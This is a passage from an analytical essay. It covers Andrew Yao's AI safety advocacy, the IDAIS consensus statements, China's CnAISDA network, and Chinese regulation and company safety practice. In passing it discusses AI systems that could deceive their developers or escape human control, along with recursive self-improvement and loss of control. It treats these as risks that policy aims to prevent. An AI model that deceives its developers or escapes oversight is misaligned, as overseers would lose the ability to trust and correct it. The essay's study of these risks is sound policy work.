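Yao also co-authored a paper outside the dialogues with Xue Lan, a Tsinghua policy scholar, and others, according to Singer and colleagues. "Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress", published in the journal Science in May 2024, warns of large-scale misuse and of "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems". Researchers normally answer for papers that carry their names, so co-authorship is slightly better evidence of Yao's views than a signature on a statement, though with so many prominent authors it is hard to know what he contributed.

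Yao has sometimes described the danger in stronger terms than the texts he signed. The Oxford signatories wrote that AI "may" pose an existential risk in the coming decades, while Yao said in Shanghai that there was "absolutely no question" that people would be eliminated if they did nothing. The Beijing signatories wanted to forbid systems with the ability to deceive, and Yao said that intelligent enough models *will* deceive. The difference may be due more to the setting than to any disagreement, since a speaker can be looser than a group that has to agree on every word.

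Yao has signed requests for mandatory registration, immediate shutdown of systems that cross red lines, spending a third of companies' AI research budgets on safety, and legal power to delay releases. The remedies he proposed in his own speeches and interviews are much weaker. There he asked for cooperation, safety governance and fairer access, which almost no government would refuse. He may support every measure in the requests he signed, but his signatures are the main evidence of that.

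### The China AI Safety and Development Association

Yao's clearest practical step outside IDAIS was his part in the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which represents China in talks with other countries' AI safety institutes. Britain and the United States had announced the first such institutes at the Bletchley summit in November 2023. Singer and colleagues interviewed dozens of people and found that a small group of well-connected Chinese experts then pressed for a Chinese equivalent. Several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea at a Beijing conference in June 2024, and the next month the Communist Party's leadership set a goal of creating a system to supervise AI safety. Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai bid for the role.

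CnAISDA is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of AI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Yao's Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, so no single institution had to be chosen. When Singer and colleagues wrote in June 2025, it appeared to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own, whereas the British institute had started with £50 million a year. Some members test AI models, but the network itself showed few signs of taking on domestic safety work. Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, said the government had supported its creation, but its exact relationship with the government was unclear. Its name also varies with the audience, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese.

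CnAISDA debuted at the Paris side event on 11 February 2025. MIRI mistakenly dates its founding to June 2025, perhaps because Singer and colleagues published their study that month. Yao's institute helped host the event and he gave the keynote, while Xue Lan chaired it and explained the network's purpose. Singer and colleagues count Yao among the notable figures involved in building CnAISDA, but they call Fu Ying its public champion and do not describe what Yao did before the launch. He clearly lent the network his name and his institute's support, but it is unknown whether he also did much of the persuading.

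The organisers shared a document in Paris that uses ideas from the dialogues. The English version calls for scientific consensus on red lines and for "early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Chinese version calls only for early warning (预警) about such systems, without thresholds. Setting a threshold means deciding in advance what level of capability is too close to danger, so the Chinese request is easier to satisfy. The English phrase matches the Venice statement from five months earlier, which Yao and Fu Ying had both signed, so either of them, or someone else, could have brought it to the network.

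Tsinghua University described the Safe AI Forum's visit to Yao's college in March 2026 as a joint AI safety seminar, but reported no resulting research project.

### Training the people who build AI

One objection to Yao's warnings is that he has done much to speed up the technology he warns about. He founded the Yao Class, an elite undergraduate computing programme at Tsinghua, which Singer and colleagues describe as a feeder for some of China's leading AI start-ups and research institutions. Meaghan Tobin of The New York Times wrote in September 2024 that his course "has minted the founders of many of China's top tech companies". The stated goals of his College of AI are pioneering research and training top talent. He also chairs an academic AI conference that first met in July 2026.

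Yao can teach AI without hypocrisy, because none of the remarks above calls for a halt to it. He believes AI will make life better if people govern it well and may destroy them if they do nothing. But his point about guarantees makes his teaching harder to defend. If nobody can prove that advanced systems are safe, each graduate who makes them more capable adds to the problem unless others are making progress toward such a proof.

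Yao's defenders can reply that his closeness to the industry gives his warnings more weight. Xi Jinping has praised his scientific work in a public letter, and the founders of AI companies may take a former teacher more seriously than a foreign campaigner. Defenders can also argue that he has less reason than an outside critic to exaggerate the danger, because his institutions benefit from enthusiasm for AI. That last argument has limits, since saying a technology is powerful enough to eliminate humanity can also make it sound worth funding.

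The reply explains why people might listen to Yao, but it does not show how highly he ranks safety among his priorities. The share of his institutions' money and staff that goes into safety research would be better evidence. The Oxford signatories, including Yao, set a minimum share for AI companies and government funders but not for universities, so the minimum does not apply to the college he runs.

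## What followed in China and what the endorsement shows

Yao always signed alongside others from China, some of whom were closer to government or industry than he was. Chinese leaders have become more willing to talk about losing control of AI, but there is little evidence that the dialogues caused this change. By late 2026, China had only partly met one of the dialogues' central requests and had not met two others.

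### The other Chinese signatories

Only four of the nineteen Oxford signatories worked at institutions in mainland China: Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Zhang Hongjiang and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The lists that IDAIS published for the first four meetings show how the group grew. The table counts each person once, under their main post.

| Meeting | All signatories | From China | Former officials | State-linked institutes | Companies | Universities and others |
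|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | 19 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Beijing | 24 | 13 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Venice | 31 | 11 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Shanghai | 32 | 15 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 8 |

*International Dialogues on AI Safety*, a page on FAR.AI's website, also lists Ya-Qin Zhang as a signatory in Venice, which would bring the total to twelve. Tsinghua's headline about London named Yao and Zhang alongside Bengio, but it is unclear whether any former officials or company leaders from China signed there.

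The totals partly reflect who hosted each dialogue. Three leaders of the Beijing Academy of AI signed in Beijing, where the academy was host. Two researchers from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and two from Yao's Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute signed in Shanghai. The two from Yao's institute, Xu Wei and He Tianxing, also work under him at Tsinghua, so their signatures add little independent support to his.

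The signatories' jobs are more informative than their number. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, is the only former official among them and signed in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. Wei Kai and Hu Naying, who signed in Shanghai, work at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, and hold posts in a national alliance of AI companies. They were probably better placed than most professors to get an idea into Chinese technical standards.

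Four business leaders signed in Beijing: Zhang Peng of Zhipu, Li Hang of ByteDance, Tian Tian of the AI company RealAI and the investor Edward Tian. Tang Jie of Zhipu signed in Venice, and Tian Tian signed again in Shanghai, along with Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the AI developer StepFun. Tang is also among the first names on *Individual Signatories*, the list for a later petition, the Global Call for AI Red Lines. According to Thorbecke's (2026) Bloomberg Opinion column, *The AI arms race has a new front*, he recently said that making recursive self-improvement safe would take international cooperation. Nobody from Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek or Moonshot is listed as a signatory of any of the four dialogue statements.

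### Meetings with Chinese officials

On the second day of the Beijing dialogue, the scientists met senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the AI company 01.AI. They presented the red lines and discussed existential risk, and the officials "expressed enthusiasm about the consensus statement", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. After the Shanghai dialogue, participants also presented their statement to senior officials and technology executives. IDAIS did not report how these officials reacted.

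Both accounts come from the organisers, who did not name the officials or their ministries. The officials' reported enthusiasm does not amount to a promise to act.

The Financial Times saw "tacit official endorsement" in the Beijing dialogue. That is a fair reading of the meeting, since foreign scientists could hardly have met senior officials in the capital without the government's consent. It fits the statement less well, because a government can find it useful to host a discussion of red lines without wanting any of them to bind its own companies.

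Ya-Qin Zhang went further after the Venice dialogue. In the IDAIS press release *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, he called the IDAIS statements "a critical and credible source of references for many governments", including China's, in making policy and regulations. As a Tsinghua professor and former president of Baidu, Zhang knows Chinese officials and companies well, so he may have seen this happen. But he was praising dialogues he co-founded, and he named no regulation, ministry or passage that anyone could check.

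### What Chinese leaders and regulators have done

A framework of voluntary safety commitments for Chinese AI companies appeared in July 2025, the same month as the Shanghai dialogue. A year later, Xi Jinping gave the keynote speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In the translation that MIRI quoted, he said that people must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", and called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, called this Xi's first known mention of loss-of-control risks specific to AI. Her comment appeared in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments on the conference. Xi had also raised loss of control in January, but about future technologies in general.

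China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published the third version of its AI safety framework on 14 September 2026. It worked on the framework with research institutes and companies under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, according to Xinhua's official announcement, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes AI as already showing signs of accelerating its own progress through recursive self-improvement. The drafters wrote that people need to watch whether the speed and direction of this progress will exceed human foresight and control. One of their five principles is to ensure trustworthy use and prevent loss of control. They also made promoting AI innovation the "first priority" (第一要务).

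Thorbecke wrote that this version "explicitly adds" loss of control, but in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) had already found the concern in the previous year's version. The framework is not law, but Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, explained in a television interview that regulators can use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies (华侨网, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026).

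A law could go further. Thorbecke reported that Chinese officials recently announced plans for legislation on the full life cycle of AI. Until a draft appears, it is unclear whether the law will address catastrophic risks or mainly matters such as content, data and liability.

Diplomacy with the United States has produced little so far. *AISN #82*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, reports that in September 2026 Xi spent three days at the White House and the two countries began a dialogue on AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Xi and Donald Trump met again in November in Shenzhen. The Chinese readout included one line on AI, which called for better communication, preventing security risks and keeping AI "always under human control". Trump told reporters that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Thorbecke had hoped for more and harshly criticized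 the result.

### What Chinese companies publish about safety

SemiAnalysis, an American technology research firm, counted 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found a published safety test result that it could match to the specific model for 31 of them, or 3.6 per cent. Only nine models had such a result by launch day. It found no safety disclosure for 813 models. These figures come from China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which drew on a Reuters report.

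Thorbecke described the 31 models as "accompanied by a published safety report", which is too generous because a single test result is much less than a safety report, and most of the 31 were released before their results were published. But the figure may also make the companies look worse than they are, since they could have tested models privately. Counting releases gives a minor model as much weight as a flagship, and models from 2021 posed few of the dangers that worried the IDAIS signatories. So the figure is good evidence that Chinese companies rarely publish safety results, but weak evidence about how often they test.

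Several companies have recently done more, according to Thorbecke. Tencent published an 81-page system card for its Hy4 model, describing the model's abilities and risks. The card included outside evaluations of frontier risks, a first for a major Chinese AI company. DeepSeek commissioned a third party to assess whether its V4 Pro could escape human control. Zhipu (also called Z.ai) carried out security reviews before releasing the parameters of GLM 5.3 in stages.

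Moonshot reduced the cyber capabilities of its latest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, for safety. That goes further than publishing a document, but Thorbecke did not say how much hacking ability the model kept.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) graded nine companies before most of these steps. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D-minus and DeepSeek an F. The highest grade was only a C-plus, for Anthropic, and two Western companies, xAI and Mistral, also failed. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, signed the Oxford and Shanghai statements, so the index is not independent of the people who made the requests. Still, the grades suggest that poor safety practice is not limited to China.

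### Three requests compared with Chinese practice

China partly meets the request for registration and testing before release. Since August 2023, its interim rules on generative AI have required providers of services offered to the public that could influence public opinion to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. These rules predate IDAIS, so they did not result from the Oxford statement. They also apply only to public services, whereas the Beijing signatories wanted governments to register large training runs as well. The rules may therefore not cover a model that a company uses only to speed up its own research, even though such a model could be among the most dangerous.

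The testing also has a different purpose. Chinese authorities began building a safety benchmark for AI models in July 2026, according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026). It covers risks such as data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). These are real problems, but a model could do well on both and still help someone make a biological weapon. In DigiChina's forum, Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China wrote that she expects more testing of capabilities before release and stricter limits on what companies may release. If she is right, China will come much closer to what the signatories wanted.

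As far as outsiders can tell, developers have not met the request to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Tencent's system card shows a lot of testing, but not what share of the budget it took. A company could publish excellent test results and still spend nearly all of its research budget on making its models more capable. The signatories themselves weakened this request from Venice onwards, so they can hardly expect governments to insist on it.

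The call for agreed red lines is also unmet. Xi agreed with Joe Biden in November 2024 that AI should not control nuclear weapons. After the Shenzhen meeting, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders also agreed that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions. Both points limit what armies may do with AI, and neither is among the five Beijing red lines, which concern what AI systems can do. The drafters of the September framework came closer by naming recursive self-improvement in the preface, but they asked for vigilance rather than a ban. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026), published in December, still treated global guardrails against loss of control as a goal not yet achieved, which would need both the United States and China.

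### Did the scientists change Chinese policy?

Years of warnings from some of China's most respected scientists probably had at least some effect. Signatories presented two statements to senior officials, and some of them work in bodies that advise the state. Chinese experts also pushed successfully for CnAISDA, the network that represents China in talks with foreign AI safety institutes. Official warnings about loss of control then became more prominent.

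The timing supports this view less than it seems to, because some of the official language predates the dialogues. In July 2023, three months before the Oxford meeting, China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, called for mechanisms to warn of AI risks and keep them within human control. MIRI quotes him as wanting people to have "the ability to press the stop button at critical moments". China then announced its Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, the first day of the Oxford dialogue and thirteen days before the signatories published their statement. According to Xinhua, the later safety frameworks carry out that initiative. Scientists may well have influenced these early texts, but not through an IDAIS statement.

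Shared vocabulary does not prove that the statements had influence either. Xi spoke in 2026 of "inherent and secondary" AI risks (内生和衍生风险), and Arcesati thought the phrase might hint at concern about flaws in how models are designed. The same terms are headings in TC260's framework, so Xi's speechwriters could have taken them from there rather than from a consensus statement. The term "red line" can also mislead. Wen's television interviewer used it for prohibited conduct by people downloading and using open-source models, whereas the Beijing signatories wanted to limit the systems themselves.

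Even "control" may mean something different in Chinese policy from what the IDAIS signatories meant. Arcesati pointed out that 可控 ("controllable") can refer there to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. An essay published in the Communist Party's main theory journal the day before Xi's speech seemed to her to use human control broadly, to include preserving people's judgement and power. Alignment is a narrower idea. It means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend. A model that never criticises the party would be under political control but might still deceive its developers. Arcesati therefore thought it unclear whether China's leaders worry about alignment as safety researchers understand it.

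Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a consultancy, gave a different explanation in the same forum. She said that when Chinese models lagged behind, officials saw the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem and thought it enough to regulate applications. Now that the models are nearing the frontier, China faces the problem itself. This explanation fits companies' actions fairly well. Tencent, DeepSeek and Moonshot all took notable steps in late 2026, though none of their leaders signed the statements from Oxford to Shanghai. A Zhipu leader did sign, and Zhipu also took a step, but signing was clearly not necessary for a company to act.

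Lu also saw a diplomatic motive, since a country that wants to lead global AI governance and sell its models abroad needs to show that it shares foreign concerns. Schaefer's comments support this. She described the new Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization as a bid to compete with the United States and draw developing countries towards Chinese AI. If diplomacy were the only motive, China's rules at home should stay weaker than its speeches to foreigners. So far they have, although the planned law could change that.

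Thorbecke put more weight on the party's self-interest. Chinese officials still publicly dismiss existential threats as American fearmongering, she wrote, but the party has little reason to tolerate machines that could weaken its grip on power. If she is right, China would be a more reliable partner on loss of control than its officials' scepticism suggests. But a party that wants control may not want outside auditors or foreign inspectors.

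These explanations are compatible with some influence from scientists. Leaders may have taken up the subject because Chinese models improved, and then used ideas that Chinese scientists had ready. In that case the dialogues would have affected the content of China's policy more than its timing. That seems the most likely form of influence, but for now it is a guess.

The endorsement has some value even if it changed no policy, because public warnings from Yao, Fu Ying and company leaders make it harder to claim that nobody influential in China takes the danger seriously. These warnings do not show that China would accept a limit if the United States did, because only the Chinese government can decide that.

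Proving influence would require connecting a particular idea to a particular decision. The best evidence would be dated drafts of a regulation that changed after officials received a statement, or an official with no stake in IDAIS explaining where a clause came from. Distinctive technical content would also help. Many people call for AI to stay under human control, but a Chinese law that required a safety case once a model passed an early-warning threshold would closely resemble the Venice proposal. Even then, investigators would have to rule out other sources, since Western companies and governments also use safety cases and early-warning thresholds.
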